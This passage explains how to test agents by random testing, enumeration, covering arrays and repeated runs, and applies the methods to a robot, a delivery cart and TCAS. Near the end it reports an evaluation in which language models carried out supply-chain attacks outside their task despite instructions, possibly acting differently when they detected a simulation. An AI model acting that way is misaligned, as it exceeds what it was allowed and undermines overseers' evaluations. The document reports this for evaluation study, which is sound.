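Andrews and colleagues calculate how many failing states random testing needs to beat an ordered enumeration. Suppose that the enumeration reaches its first failure after N/a tests, so that a = 1,000 means a thousandth of the way through the list. The same number of random tests all miss with probability:

(1 − f/N)^(N/a) ≈ e^(−f/a)

Suppose f initial states lead to failure, and enumeration finds the first of them after testing 1/a of all the states. The probability that random testing finds no failure in the same number of tests is about e^(−f/a), which is below one half when f is greater than about 0.69a. For example, if enumeration finds its first failure a thousandth of the way through, random testing has a better than even chance of finding one sooner once there are about 693 failing states.

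The size of the list, N, has cancelled out. In a list of a million states, 693 failing states make up about 0.07% of the list, and in a list of a billion they make up about 0.00007%. If enumeration finds its first failure at the same fraction of a longer list, random testing can therefore reach a failure sooner than enumeration at a lower failure density.

The threshold depends on the tester's goal. Random testing has an even chance of being faster if there are 0.69a failing states, but f must exceed a for its average wait to be shorter, because that average is N/f tests. Suppose the failures are evenly spaced and enumeration finds the first one after N/f tests. Random testing then has a 63% chance of finding a failure by that point, but its average wait is also N/f, because its unlucky runs can last much longer.

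A tester also cannot know a before running the enumeration, so the formula is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. Andrews and colleagues conclude that ordered enumeration is unreliable because its speed depends on where the failures are. They recommend random testing during development and consider enumeration more attractive once long random runs find no failures.

### An experiment with Java collections

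This analysis was tested on 16 classes from Java's standard library, which store data in lists, sets, hash tables and similar structures. Each test was a sequence of calls to one class's methods. The bound allowed two values for each basic type, such as 0 and 100 for whole numbers.

Andrews and colleagues made faulty versions, known as mutants, by changing an operator or a constant, reversing a decision or deleting a statement. They ran each test on both the original and the mutant, and counted a failure if the errors raised or the final values differed. Of the 1,293 mutants that compiled, 435 differed from the original in at least one test. The researchers treated the rest as equivalent to the original, although some may have contained faults that neither method found.

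For this first step, random testing used 1,000 sequences each of 10, 100 and 1,000 calls. Enumeration used sequences of three, four and five calls, with a 30-minute limit. Random testing found 434 of the 435 mutants. Only enumeration found the last one, a hash table that kept its entries in a different order, so it printed different text.

The second step compared how many tests each method needed to find a mutant, using sequences of one to eight calls. Enumeration needed fewer tests for more than half of the mutants only at some lengths from one to three calls. At four to eight calls, random testing needed fewer tests for most mutants. This comparison included only mutants that random testing found within 1,000 tests, so it left out the ones random testing was worst at finding. A complete enumeration at a given length could still find failures that the same number of random tests would miss.

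Random testing also found far more failures per second of processor time. Its rate was lowest for single calls, at 3.70 failures per second, and reached 15.44 for eight calls. Enumeration's rate was highest for two calls, at 0.0014, and fell to 0.00018 for eight. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because enumeration stopped at its first failure while random testing continued. Andrews and colleagues also used a simple enumeration that did not merge symmetrical tests. They note that merging could remove the disadvantage if it made enumeration at least 2,000 times faster.

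The results of Andrews and colleagues look less favourable to enumeration than those of Marinov and colleagues, who found little overall difference between small exhaustive sets and random samples of larger inputs. One possible reason is that few of the tests in the earlier work failed. Andrews and colleagues suggest this was because its bounds were just large enough to reveal the faults.

### A shuffled list that was not well shuffled

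A third strategy in the experiment was supposed to combine the advantages of the other two. It numbered all the tests and ran each once in an apparently random order. In theory it should have needed no more tests than random testing on average, but it usually found fewer mutants. Making the sequences longer than eight calls hardly increased the number it found.

The problem was how the program shuffled the tests. It chose each test by adding a large prime number to the previous test's number, and wrapped around to the start when it passed the end of the list. This visits every test eventually, but the order can be far from random. If a tester numbers the cart's states from 0 to 999 and moves on by 7 each time, the first 100 tests never include a cart with more than seven parcels. A step of 667 produces the order 0, 667, 334, 1, 668, 335, 2 and so on, which amounts to three slow counts through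 neighbouring states. The failing state, number 999, comes up at the 998th test.

For long sequences of calls, the list was so much longer than the step that the program explored only the beginning of the list. Making the sequences one call longer then produced the same tests as before, each with the same extra call at the end.

A proper shuffle avoids this problem. A numbered list of the robot's 35,840,000 states fits easily in a computer's memory, so a tester can shuffle it with a standard method before starting. A list too long to shuffle this way is usually also too long to finish, and plain random testing will seldom repeat a state. Andrews and colleagues also recommend plain random testing for very large lists, because the extra calculation needed to avoid repeats can take more time than it saves.

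### The effect of longer tests

Longer sequences gave random testing two advantages. They raised the failure density, and they made the enumeration much longer.

Suppose that a program accepts ten different calls and fails whenever call A comes immediately before call B. With two calls, one of the 100 possible sequences fails. With three calls, A and B can come first or last, with ten choices for the other call, so 20 of 1,000 sequences fail. The general calculation uses j possible calls, a single failing sequence of length k and tests of length n. The number of failing tests, F(n), is zero if n is less than k, and one if n equals k. For longer tests:

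F(n) = j × F(n − 1) + jⁿ⁻ᵏ − F(n − k)

The first term counts the tests that have already failed before the last call. The second adds those that end with the failing sequence, and the third removes those among them that had already failed earlier. The formula assumes that the failing sequence cannot overlap with itself and that the oracle detects the failure whenever the sequence occurs. For the program with ten calls, it gives:

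| Calls per test | Possible tests | Share that fail | Share that fail, divided by number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4% | 0.79% |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 13% | 0.88% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 63% | 0.63% |

If every call takes the same time, 15 calls per test is the most efficient length for random testing. At that length, enumeration would have to cover 10¹⁵ tests. Andrews and colleagues found that with realistic numbers of possible calls, the most efficient length was almost always over 1,000 calls, except for failures that a single call triggers. In their experiment, the average failure density also rose steadily as the tests became longer.

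Longer tests are not always better. With a fixed number of calls, doubling the length of each test halves the number of tests, so it helps only if each test becomes more than twice as likely to fail. *Random Test Run Length and Effectiveness*, by Andrews, Groce and colleagues, illustrates this with ten buffers, one of which overflows when it receives its tenth item. Each step writes one or two items to a random buffer. The best length is 92 steps, because short tests rarely fill the faulty buffer and long tests waste steps after it overflows. If each test stops at the overflow and its unused steps go to other tests, longer tests do no harm.

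The second example is a login protocol with a known weakness, which a simulated attacker tries to exploit by recombining messages it has overheard. The best test length is 50 steps. In longer tests, the attacker collects so many messages that it becomes less likely to choose the right one. Long tests also make failures harder to diagnose. At 50 steps, the failing sequences averaged 29 steps, although six are enough to carry out the attack.

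A tester can lengthen an agent's run by giving it several tasks without resetting it. For the robot whose gripper fails on the 14th drop, this would be the only way to find the failure on a 2 by 2 grid. However, each choice of task adds a parameter to the enumeration.

### Dividing the states into classes

In partition testing, a tester divides the states into classes that should behave alike and runs one or a few from each class instead of running every state. A tester might divide the robot's states by whether each belief is unknown, correct, too low or too high.

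In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared partition testing with the same number of random tests. They built on a model by Duran and Ntafos in which a few classes almost always fail and the rest rarely do. Partition testing was usually more likely to find a failure, but random testing was at least 80% as effective in all their variations on the model. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. If devising the classes takes time, a tester could easily run seven more random tests instead.

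In the most favourable case they considered with equal-sized classes, every state in one class fails and no others do. One test per class is then certain to find a failure. With K classes, K random tests find one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, which approaches 63% as K grows. Complete enumeration is the special case in which every state is its own class, so 1,000 random tests of the cart also have a 63% chance of finding its single failing state.

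In Hamlet and Taylor's simulations, partition testing did only slightly better when the states in each class behaved alike, though they had expected a large improvement. It had a clear advantage only when it sampled more heavily from regions where failures were likely. They therefore suggest suspicion testing, which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before, were changed late in the design or were written by the least experienced programmer. For the robot, this would mean running more tests in which it has false beliefs.

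### When each systematic test takes longer

Systematic methods can also be slower because they need time to choose each test. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul calculate how much extra time is worthwhile. They imagine an ideal systematic tester that can divide the states into classes in which either every state fails or none does. It runs one test from each class, in random order. A random test takes one unit of time, and a systematic test takes c units, including the analysis needed to find an untested class.

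Suppose that there are 100 classes of equal size, that a random test takes one second and that a systematic test takes two. After n seconds, the systematic tester has covered n/200 of the states, in the sense of having tested their class. Random testing has covered an average of 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Time | Covered by systematic testing | Covered by random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 20% | 33% |
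| 80 seconds | 40% | 55% |
| 160 seconds | 80% | 80% |
| 200 seconds | 100% | 87% |

Random testing is ahead until 160 seconds. After that, most of its tests fall into classes it has already covered, and the systematic tester overtakes it.

The same reasoning gives the break-even test time for any coverage target. With k equal classes and c seconds per systematic test, covering a share x of the states takes xkc seconds. In that time, random testing at one test per second leaves a share of about e^(−xc) uncovered. The two methods break even when this equals 1 − x, which gives c = −ln(1 − x)/x. A systematic test can therefore take up to 2.0 times as long as a random one for a target of 80%, 2.6 times for 90%, and 4.65 times for 99%.

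In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) derive an approximate upper limit on how many times longer than a random test a systematic test can take before it is less efficient on average. For classes of any size, the limit is 1/(ex − ex²), where e is about 2.718. At x = 90% this is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test that takes more than 41 milliseconds is less efficient on average. In their simulations with 1,000 classes, the actual break-even ratio at 99% never exceeded 7, whereas the formula gives 37. Real systematic methods have an even lower break-even ratio, because they do not know the true classes and so test some repeatedly and miss others.

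This result is a weak argument against enumerating an agent's initial states, because generating the next state on a list takes almost no time. Enumeration is slow because it runs many states from the same class. The result matters more for tools that analyse the program before each test, or for agents whose exact initial state takes a long time to set up.

When failures are rare, systematic testing can be worthwhile even if each test takes much longer than a random one. One of the 2015 simulations had a few very large classes and a great many tiny ones, and most of the 20 errors were in the tiny ones. Random testing found fewer than three of the errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one and still find at least as many errors in the same time.

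A tester can also start with random tests and switch to systematic ones when the average wait for a new class exceeds c. In the example with 100 equal classes, this happens after about 69 seconds, when random testing has covered half of them. Systematic testing covers the other 50 in 100 seconds, so the combined method finishes in about 169 seconds instead of 200. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, and often better than both.

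### Why enumeration did better on the robot

Winikoff's enumeration found two error classes that his 100 random tests missed. This doesn't contradict the evidence for random testing, because he compared the error classes that each method found, not the time to the first failure. His enumeration had many failures to find, since about 97% of its 35,840,000 states include a false belief about at least one location, and every false belief leads to some kind of error. Under the settings assumed earlier for his random generator, about 27% of randomly generated states would include one, so random testing would also find its first failure within about four tests on average.

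The two methods also drew states from different distributions. False beliefs were rare in the generator's states and common in the enumerated ones, so 100 uniform draws from the enumerated states would very probably have found the stuck robot too. This fits Hamlet and Taylor's finding that systematic methods gain most when they sample more heavily where failures are likely.

The robot whose battery lasts 25 steps is a better example of what enumeration itself can add, because it fails from only four of the 57,344 listed initial states. A complete enumeration would be certain to find all four, while a tester who ran 57,344 uniform random tests would have about a 1.8% chance of finding none of them.

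## Covering combinations or spreading samples instead of testing every state

When there are too many initial states to test them all, a tester can still choose tests systematically instead of drawing them at random. If each parameter has a few separate values, a small set of tests can include every combination of values for any two or three parameters. If the parameters are continuous, the tester can spread the tests evenly over their ranges.

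### A covering array written out

Suppose that four conditions might affect the delivery cart, and that each is either true or false. There are 16 combinations, but these five tests include every pair of values:

| Test | Full load | Far from the depot | Long wait | Low battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
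| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of yes and no. This makes the table a *covering array* of strength 2, also called a 2-way or pairwise array. An array of strength t contains every combination of values for any t parameters, so if a failure condition involves at most t parameters, at least one test meets it. The array may miss failures that depend on more than t parameters. For example, no test in the table has a full cart near the depot after a short wait, so these tests would miss a failure that needed all three.

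Covering combinations takes fewer tests than full enumeration because each test covers many combinations at once. Each row above contains six pairs. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an array that covers all 3-way combinations of ten on-off parameters in 13 tests, each of which contains 120 of those combinations. Full enumeration would take 1,024 tests.

### How the size grows

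Any t parameters with v values each have vᵗ combinations, and a test can contain only one of them. A t-way array therefore needs at least vᵗ tests:

| Values per parameter | 2-way | 3-way | 4-way | 6-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the parameters have different numbers of values, the minimum is the product of the t largest numbers.

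Real arrays are somewhat larger, because some combinations inevitably appear more than once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 48,450,000 4-way combinations. Each test contains 4,845 of them, so an array with no repeats would take 10,000 tests. They estimate that a real array would take about 20,000 tests, compared with 10²⁰ for full enumeration.

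The number of parameters has much less effect than t or v. To see why, suppose a tester draws n tests at random. They miss a particular t-way combination with probability of about e^(−n/vᵗ). If there are C combinations to cover, the average number missing is C × e^(−n/vᵗ). Once this average is below one, some set of n tests must miss none at all, which happens when n exceeds:

vᵗ × ln C

For the device with 20 inputs, this gives a very loose upper limit of 177,000 tests. But doubling the inputs to 40 multiplies C by about 19 and raises the limit by only 17%, while full enumeration grows from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ states.

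### An array for the robot

The robot on the 2 by 2 grid has twelve parameters: an amount and a belief for each location, the capacity, the load, the number of bins and the robot's position. Getting stuck depends on three of them, the amount and belief at one location and the capacity, so every 3-way array contains the failure condition. Each of the four beliefs has five possible values, so covering every combination of any three beliefs takes at least 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 tests. Kuhn and colleagues' rule of thumb is that real arrays may be two to three times the minimum, which is 250 to 375 tests here, compared with 35.8 million for the full enumeration.

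For this error, an array is not much better than uniform random testing, since 24 uniform draws already have a 95% chance of including the failure condition. It improves more on Winikoff's generator, which seldom produced a belief of 1, because an array has to include every value, however rare that value is in service.

Arrays are much less useful for the robot whose battery lasts 25 steps, because it fails only when seven parameters have particular values: the capacity, load, number of bins, starting position and amount of rubbish at each of three locations. With all beliefs "unknown", a 7-way array needs at least 14,336 tests, a quarter of the full enumeration.

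Even when an array contains the failure condition, the failure may not show. If the robot picks endlessly at another location, the run can end before the robot gets stuck, which testers call *masking*. If the array mixes the other values evenly, only (14/20)³, or 34%, of the tests with the stuck combination have no beliefs that are too high at the other three locations. The array includes the combination for each of four locations and both large capacities, so at least one test will probably show a stuck robot, but this is no longer certain. The tester can fix the endless picking and run the array again, or build another array in which no belief exceeds the true amount.

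When parameters constrain each other, deleting the impossible tests from a finished array can also remove permitted combinations. For example, the robot's load cannot exceed its capacity, so a test with a capacity of 3 and a load of 4 is impossible. But it may have been the only test that combined this capacity with 3 units of rubbish and a belief of 1 at some location. The tester therefore needs to give the constraints to the tool that builds the array, so that it can put every permitted combination into a permitted test.

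### How many parameters real failures involve

A tester has to choose t without knowing the failures. Kuhn and colleagues therefore collected data on how many conditions it took to trigger failures in existing software. They examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies:

- In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws. Only three flaws needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.
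- In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. None needed more than six.
- In the Remote Agent, which planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that affected the correctness of plans or the search for one. They found only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

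Based on these data, Kuhn and colleagues suggest a strength of 4 to 6 for software that must be dependable. Kuhn's employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later extended the work. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that in thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all failures involved at most six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this the interaction rule and describes testing at this strength as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that such testing cannot guarantee finding every defect.

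The data probably understate the number of conditions somewhat. A failure that needs eight conditions may never happen while anyone is watching, so it would go unreported. The medical study could use only 109 of 342 recalls because the others gave too little information, and complicated failures may be harder to describe. But Kuhn and colleagues counted conditions cautiously when a browser or server report was unclear, so some failures attributed to many conditions may have needed fewer.

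They also warn that arrays may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events. This matters for agents because they take a long series of actions from each initial state. A few conditions at the start can still cause a failure much later, as they do for the stuck robot, but no array of initial states covers events during the run. The interaction rule, like the small scope hypothesis, may not hold for learned agents.

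### Arrays compared with random tests

In *Algorithmic Input Generation for More Effective Software Testing*, Epifanovskaya, Meeson and colleagues compared arrays with random tests on part of TCAS, a system that warns airline pilots of possible mid-air collisions. They made 28 faulty versions of the program, each with one small change, and used a formal model of the correct behaviour as the oracle. The program has 12 inputs, and the values they chose for the arrays give 460,800 combinations.

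| Strength | Number of tests | Faulty versions detected by the array | Faulty versions detected by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 16 | 19 |
| 4 | 1,215 | 21 | 23 |
| 5 | 3,607 | 27 | 26 |
| 6 | 11,018 | 27 | 26 |

Random tests did better at strengths 3 and 4, and covering arrays did slightly better at 5 and 6. Epifanovskaya and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from running more tests.

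One fault required a specific combination of six inputs, and none of the random sets detected it. To show how rare such a combination can be, Epifanovskaya and colleagues take the six inputs with the most values. These have 7,200 possible combinations of values, so about 11,000 random tests have a 22% chance of missing any given one, while a 6-way array always contains it. The 3-way, 4-way and 5-way arrays also detected the fault, although they were not guaranteed to.

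The arrays missed a different fault because of the values chosen for one input, the vertical distance between the aircraft. The correct program checks whether this distance is greater than 600, and the faulty one checks whether it is greater than 500. The arrays included only the values 299, 300 and 601, for which both programs give the same answer, so an array of any strength built from these values would have missed the fault.

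Epifanovskaya and colleagues then built arrays from ranges and replaced each range with a random value from it. One such 6-way array, with 3,837 tests, detected all 28 faulty versions. Three 4-way arrays, which differed in the order of the ranges and in the random values, detected 23, 17 and 25 of them. This variation is much larger than the differences between arrays and random tests in the table, so one set of tests from each method is not enough to rank the two.

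*An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing*, by Wu, Nie and colleagues, is a much larger comparison. It used nine real programs and 1,683 scenarios, which varied the failure rate and how much the tester knew about the parameters and constraints. The methods differed significantly when failure rates were low. Covering arrays did at least as well as random and adaptive random testing in 98% of the scenarios. Adaptive random testing, which keeps its tests far apart, was comparable to covering arrays in 96%, but needed up to 3.5 times as much computation for highly constrained programs. When the tester did not know the constraints of such a program, a large set of random tests was as effective as either of the other methods and took much less computation to generate.

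### Grids and random points for continuous parameters

The missed TCAS fault shows the risk of replacing a range with a few values. A regular grid limits this risk, because any failing cube wider than the grid's spacing must contain a test point. If a tester divides each parameter's range into ten equal parts and tests every combination of their midpoints, the spacing is 10% of each range.

A grid with ten values for each of d parameters has 10ᵈ points, so seven parameters take ten million runs. The same number of uniform random points would have about a 63% chance of hitting a cube of failing states that spans 10% of each parameter's range.

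Some failing regions are thin bands rather than cubes. Suppose the cart slips at any load when the slope of the floor is within a band that covers 4% of its range. A 10 by 10 grid over slope and load has 100 points but only ten different slopes. If the band could be anywhere, the chance that one of the ten falls inside it is about 40%. With 100 random points, which have 100 different slopes, the chance that at least one falls inside is about 98%. Most of the grid's tests only vary the load, which has no effect on this failure. Adding a third parameter that also has no effect would increase the grid to 1,000 points and still try only ten slopes.

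### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling tries many different values of every parameter, as random testing does, but spaces them evenly. To plan five tests of the cart with slopes from 0 to 10 degrees and loads from 0 to 50 kilograms, the tester takes these steps:

1. Divide each range into five equal intervals, one for each test. The slope intervals are 2 degrees wide and the load intervals 10 kilograms.
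2. Draw one random value from each interval, for example slopes of 1.2, 3.1, 4.7, 6.4 and 9.0 degrees, and loads of 8, 13, 25, 36 and 41 kilograms.
3. Shuffle the slopes and the loads separately.
4. Combine the first slope with the first load, the second slope with the second load, and so on.

One possible result is 4.7 degrees with 36 kilograms, 9.0 with 8, 1.2 with 25, 6.4 with 41, and 3.1 with 13. Adding another parameter requires another shuffled list but no more tests.

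With n tests, the method is certain to find any failure that depends on a single parameter and covers at least 2/n of its range, because a band that wide always contains a whole interval. It makes no similar promise about combinations. The next table gives the chance that 100 tests of two parameters hit two kinds of failing region:

| Failing region | 10 by 10 grid | Uniform random | Latin hypercube |
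|---|---|---|---|
| A band covering 4% of one parameter's range | About 40% | 98% | Certain |
| A square covering 10% of both ranges | Certain | 63% | 67% |

The last figure assumes that the edges of the square line up with the intervals. Latin hypercube sampling is therefore only slightly better than random testing at finding a failure that needs a combination of values.

Anand and colleagues use this method in AIProbe, a tool for testing agents in simulation. It samples twice. In a grid world where the agent has to avoid lava, for example, AIProbe first chooses the grid size and the number of lava tiles, then the positions of the tiles and the agent's start and goal. A separate planner tries to solve each task, so the tester can tell agent errors from impossible tasks.

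Anand and colleagues compared AIProbe with two *fuzzers*, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which repeatedly modify earlier tests to look for failures. This table shows the average number of distinct failures, which include impossible tasks:

| Simulated task | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | AIProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 9 | 17 | 54 |
| Three agents covering three landmarks | 52 | 85 | 139 |
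| Walking on two legs over obstacles | 126 | 658 | 7,880 |
| Flappy Bird, a game of flying between pipes | 3,125 | 1,377 | 7,277 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 2,160 | 213,585 | 6,776 |

AIProbe ran 10,000 tests per repetition and found the most failures in four of the five tasks, although each fuzzer ran for 12 hours per repetition and tried far more tests. In the fifth task, the lava grid, CureFuzz found over 30 times as many failures as AIProbe. But every failure AIProbe found there with the original agent came from a task that was impossible to complete, so its total doesn't measure the agent's mistakes.

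These results are weak evidence for Latin hypercube sampling itself, because Anand and colleagues did not test plain random sampling, which might also have beaten the fuzzers. Their totals for the aircraft and Flappy Bird tasks differ between two of their tables. For the aircraft, the average is 54 in one and 483 in the other.

They also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to write tests that the agents would probably fail. In the lava grid, 8,793 of its 10,000 tests led to failures, compared with about 6,800 of AIProbe's. In Flappy Bird, its tests covered 62% of the possible combinations of intervals, while AIProbe's covered 99.9%. A tester who wants many failures quickly may prefer the language model's tests, but they are more likely to miss whole regions.

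### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing chooses each test according to where the earlier ones were. Because failing states tend to cluster, the neighbours of a passing test will probably pass too. A common version works as follows:

1. Run one random test.
2. Draw several random candidates, for example ten, without running them.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
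4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, discard the others, and return to step 2.

If the tester has already tried slopes of 2 and 7 degrees and the candidates are 3, 5 and 9.5 degrees, their distances from the nearest tried slope are 1, 2 and 2.5 degrees, so the tester tries 9.5 degrees next.

Choosing the tests can take longer than running them. With ten candidates at each step, a set of 10,000 tests requires about 500 million distance calculations, while running the waste-disposal robot 10,000 times takes less than a second. The method makes more sense for agents whose runs are slow or expensive. The tester also has to define a distance, which is difficult for some parameters. For example, it is not obvious how far a belief of "unknown" is from a belief of 2.

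Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combine spreading with a guess about where failures are likely. They test agents that learned by trial and error to maximise a reward. Their method, Priority Random Testing, sets one parameter at a time:

1. Start with one random test.
2. For each parameter, find the value farthest from all values tried so far, and choose the parameter with the largest such distance relative to its range.
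3. Give the new test a value at or near that point.
4. Keep only the earlier tests with similar values for this parameter, and use them to set the next parameter in the same way.
5. When every parameter has a value, add the test to the set and return to step 2.

For example, if a parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and the earlier values are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the farthest value is 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier value, 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is only 0.2 from 0.3 and 0.7.

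The method therefore tends to try extreme values early. Lin and colleagues use this tendency deliberately, because extreme starting positions and speeds often make a task harder. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the hardest starts are far from the balanced position. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the hardest start should be at the bottom with no speed. For that task, they swap the edges and the middle of each range so that the method tries middle values early.

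They chose agents that rarely fail and measured how many tests each method needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Priority Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 |
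| Humanoid, a walking robot | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 |

Random testing needed roughly as many tests as the formula 1/p predicts. For Cart Pole, for example, it needed 492 tests, while the formula predicted 442. Priority Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing, but on Humanoid its advantage over CureFuzz was not statistically significant.

Both fuzzers use rewards as a guide, which explains some of their poor results. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so rewards do not distinguish near misses from easy successes. In Mountain Car, rewards fall gradually towards the failing region, and MDPFuzz found its first failure after 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 passing tests that each fuzzer needed to get started. At Mountain Car's failure rate, randomly generating 2,000 passing tests would also turn up about one failure.

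The guess about difficult starts was sometimes inaccurate. In Mountain Car, the failures lay to one side of the middle, and Lin and colleagues give this as a reason their method was slower there. When they tested agents trained with other algorithms on the first three tasks, they found clusters of failures in the expected regions and isolated failures elsewhere. The method can find isolated failures only by spreading its tests, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds them less efficiently.

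The Cart Pole experiment does not separate the effect of even spacing from that of starting in difficult regions. A random generator that favoured extreme values might have done as well there, as it does for the delivery cart. To measure what spacing adds, a tester would have to compare Priority Random Testing with random tests concentrated in the same regions.

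## Agents that act differently from the same initial state

If an agent is deterministic, one run settles what it does from an initial state. Many agents are not deterministic, and can succeed from a state in one run and fail from it in the next. The variation has three main sources:

- Sampling in the model. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program around it usually draws one at random. A different word early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file or use a different tool.
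- Events in the environment. A message arrives, a website fails to load, or someone drops litter behind the robot.
- The timing of concurrent parts. When two parts of an agent run at once, either may finish first.

### Why one run per state is no longer exhaustive

Suppose that in 10% of runs the delivery cart's clock ticks just before the program adds up its three numbers, which adds a minute to the wait. From the state with ten parcels, ten doors and ten minutes, a tick raises the sum from 30 to 31. The counter stores 31 as 1, and the cart sets off normally, so that state fails in only 90% of runs. Three other states have a sum of 29. A tick raises their sum to 30, which causes the failure, so each of them fails in 10% of runs.

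Let q be the chance that a run from a particular state fails. The cart now has one state with q = 90%, three with q = 10% and 996 with q = 0. A tester who runs all 1,000 states once has a 7% chance (0.1 × 0.9³) of seeing no failures, and less than one chance in a thousand of seeing all four states fail.

The hit probability p also changes. It is now the sum, over all states, of the generator's probability of drawing each state multiplied by that state's q. With a uniform generator, p is (0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/1,000, or 1.2 in 1,000.

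### How many repeats a state needs

The calculation is the same as for random tests, with q in place of p. The chance that r independent runs all pass, (1 − q)ʳ, has to fall to 0.05 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, which gives:

r = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q)

Repeating every state multiplies the cost of the whole enumeration by r:

total cost = number of states × ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) × cost of one run

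| Chance of failure q | Repeats for a 95% chance | Runs for the cart's 1,000 states | Time for the robot's 35,840,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 21 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 | 3 months |

The tester does not know q in advance, so has to choose the smallest value worth detecting. The 95% applies to each state separately, so with 29 repeats of every state, the chance of catching all three states where the cart fails 10% of the time is about 87%.

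Language-model agents can have failure rates in this range. On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a simulated evaluation of OpenAI's models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack outside the scope of its test in 6.3% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. A tester needs about 46 repeats if q is 6.3% and about nine if it is 29.2%. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and it warned that the models may have acted differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

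*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that the testers wrote a number of different starting points, so the 6.3% is an average over them rather than the q of a single state. Suppose only one starting point in five could lead to the attack, with a q of 31.5%. A tester who ran one randomly chosen starting point 46 times would have an 80% chance of having picked one that never fails. If the tester instead chose a starting point independently at random for each of the 46 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure would still be 95%.

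### More states or more repeats

The same holds whenever a tester draws states at random and wants to find at least one failure. Suppose that a share s of the states can fail, each with probability q, and that the tester has two runs. If both start from the same random state, they both pass with probability:

1 − s + s(1 − q)² = 1 − 2sq + sq²

If they start from two independently drawn states, they both pass with probability:

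(1 − sq)² = 1 − 2sq + s²q²

Since s is at most 1, s²q² is at most sq², so two states run once each are at least as likely to reveal a failure as one state run twice. The result extends to any number of runs r and to states with different values of q, because the average of (1 − q)ʳ over the states is at least the rth power of the average of 1 − q. The two options are equally likely to reveal a failure only if every state has the same q.

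With the cart, running 1,000 random states once each has a 70% chance of producing a failure. Running 34 random states 29 times each takes almost as many runs (986) but has only a 12% chance, because the tester will probably not draw any of the four states that can fail.

This comparison assumes that running from a new state takes no longer than repeating an old one. If preparing a state takes as long as c runs, preparing it and running the agent from it r times takes as long as c + r runs. When few states can fail, the best r is roughly the one that maximises (1 − (1 − q)ʳ)/(c + r), the chance of exposing a failing state per unit of time. With c = 3, that means two runs per state if q is 50% and about nine if q is 6.3%. Preparation can be a large part of the work of testing an agent that needs a populated inbox or a set of files.

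### When repeats are still needed

A tester who wants to rule out failures within a bound has no new states to try after the first pass, so the remaining budget has to go to repeats. It is better to run the whole list once and then start again than to finish all the repeats of one state before trying the next, because the first failure usually appears sooner for the same total number of runs.

Repeats are also necessary when a particular state matters in itself, such as an emergency start, or when a tester is checking a repair. If a state failed in 6.3% of runs before the repair, ten clean runs afterwards are weak evidence that the repair worked, since the old program would have had ten clean runs 52% of the time.

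Some states need more repeats than others. AISI's tool optstop decides during an evaluation where more runs are worthwhile. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it tracks a range of plausible values for the model's performance and stops when this range is narrow enough or no longer changes. Tasks with noisy results continue to the planned limit. In tests on public benchmarks, the tool saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, gives 200 tasks with ten repeats each as a representative case.

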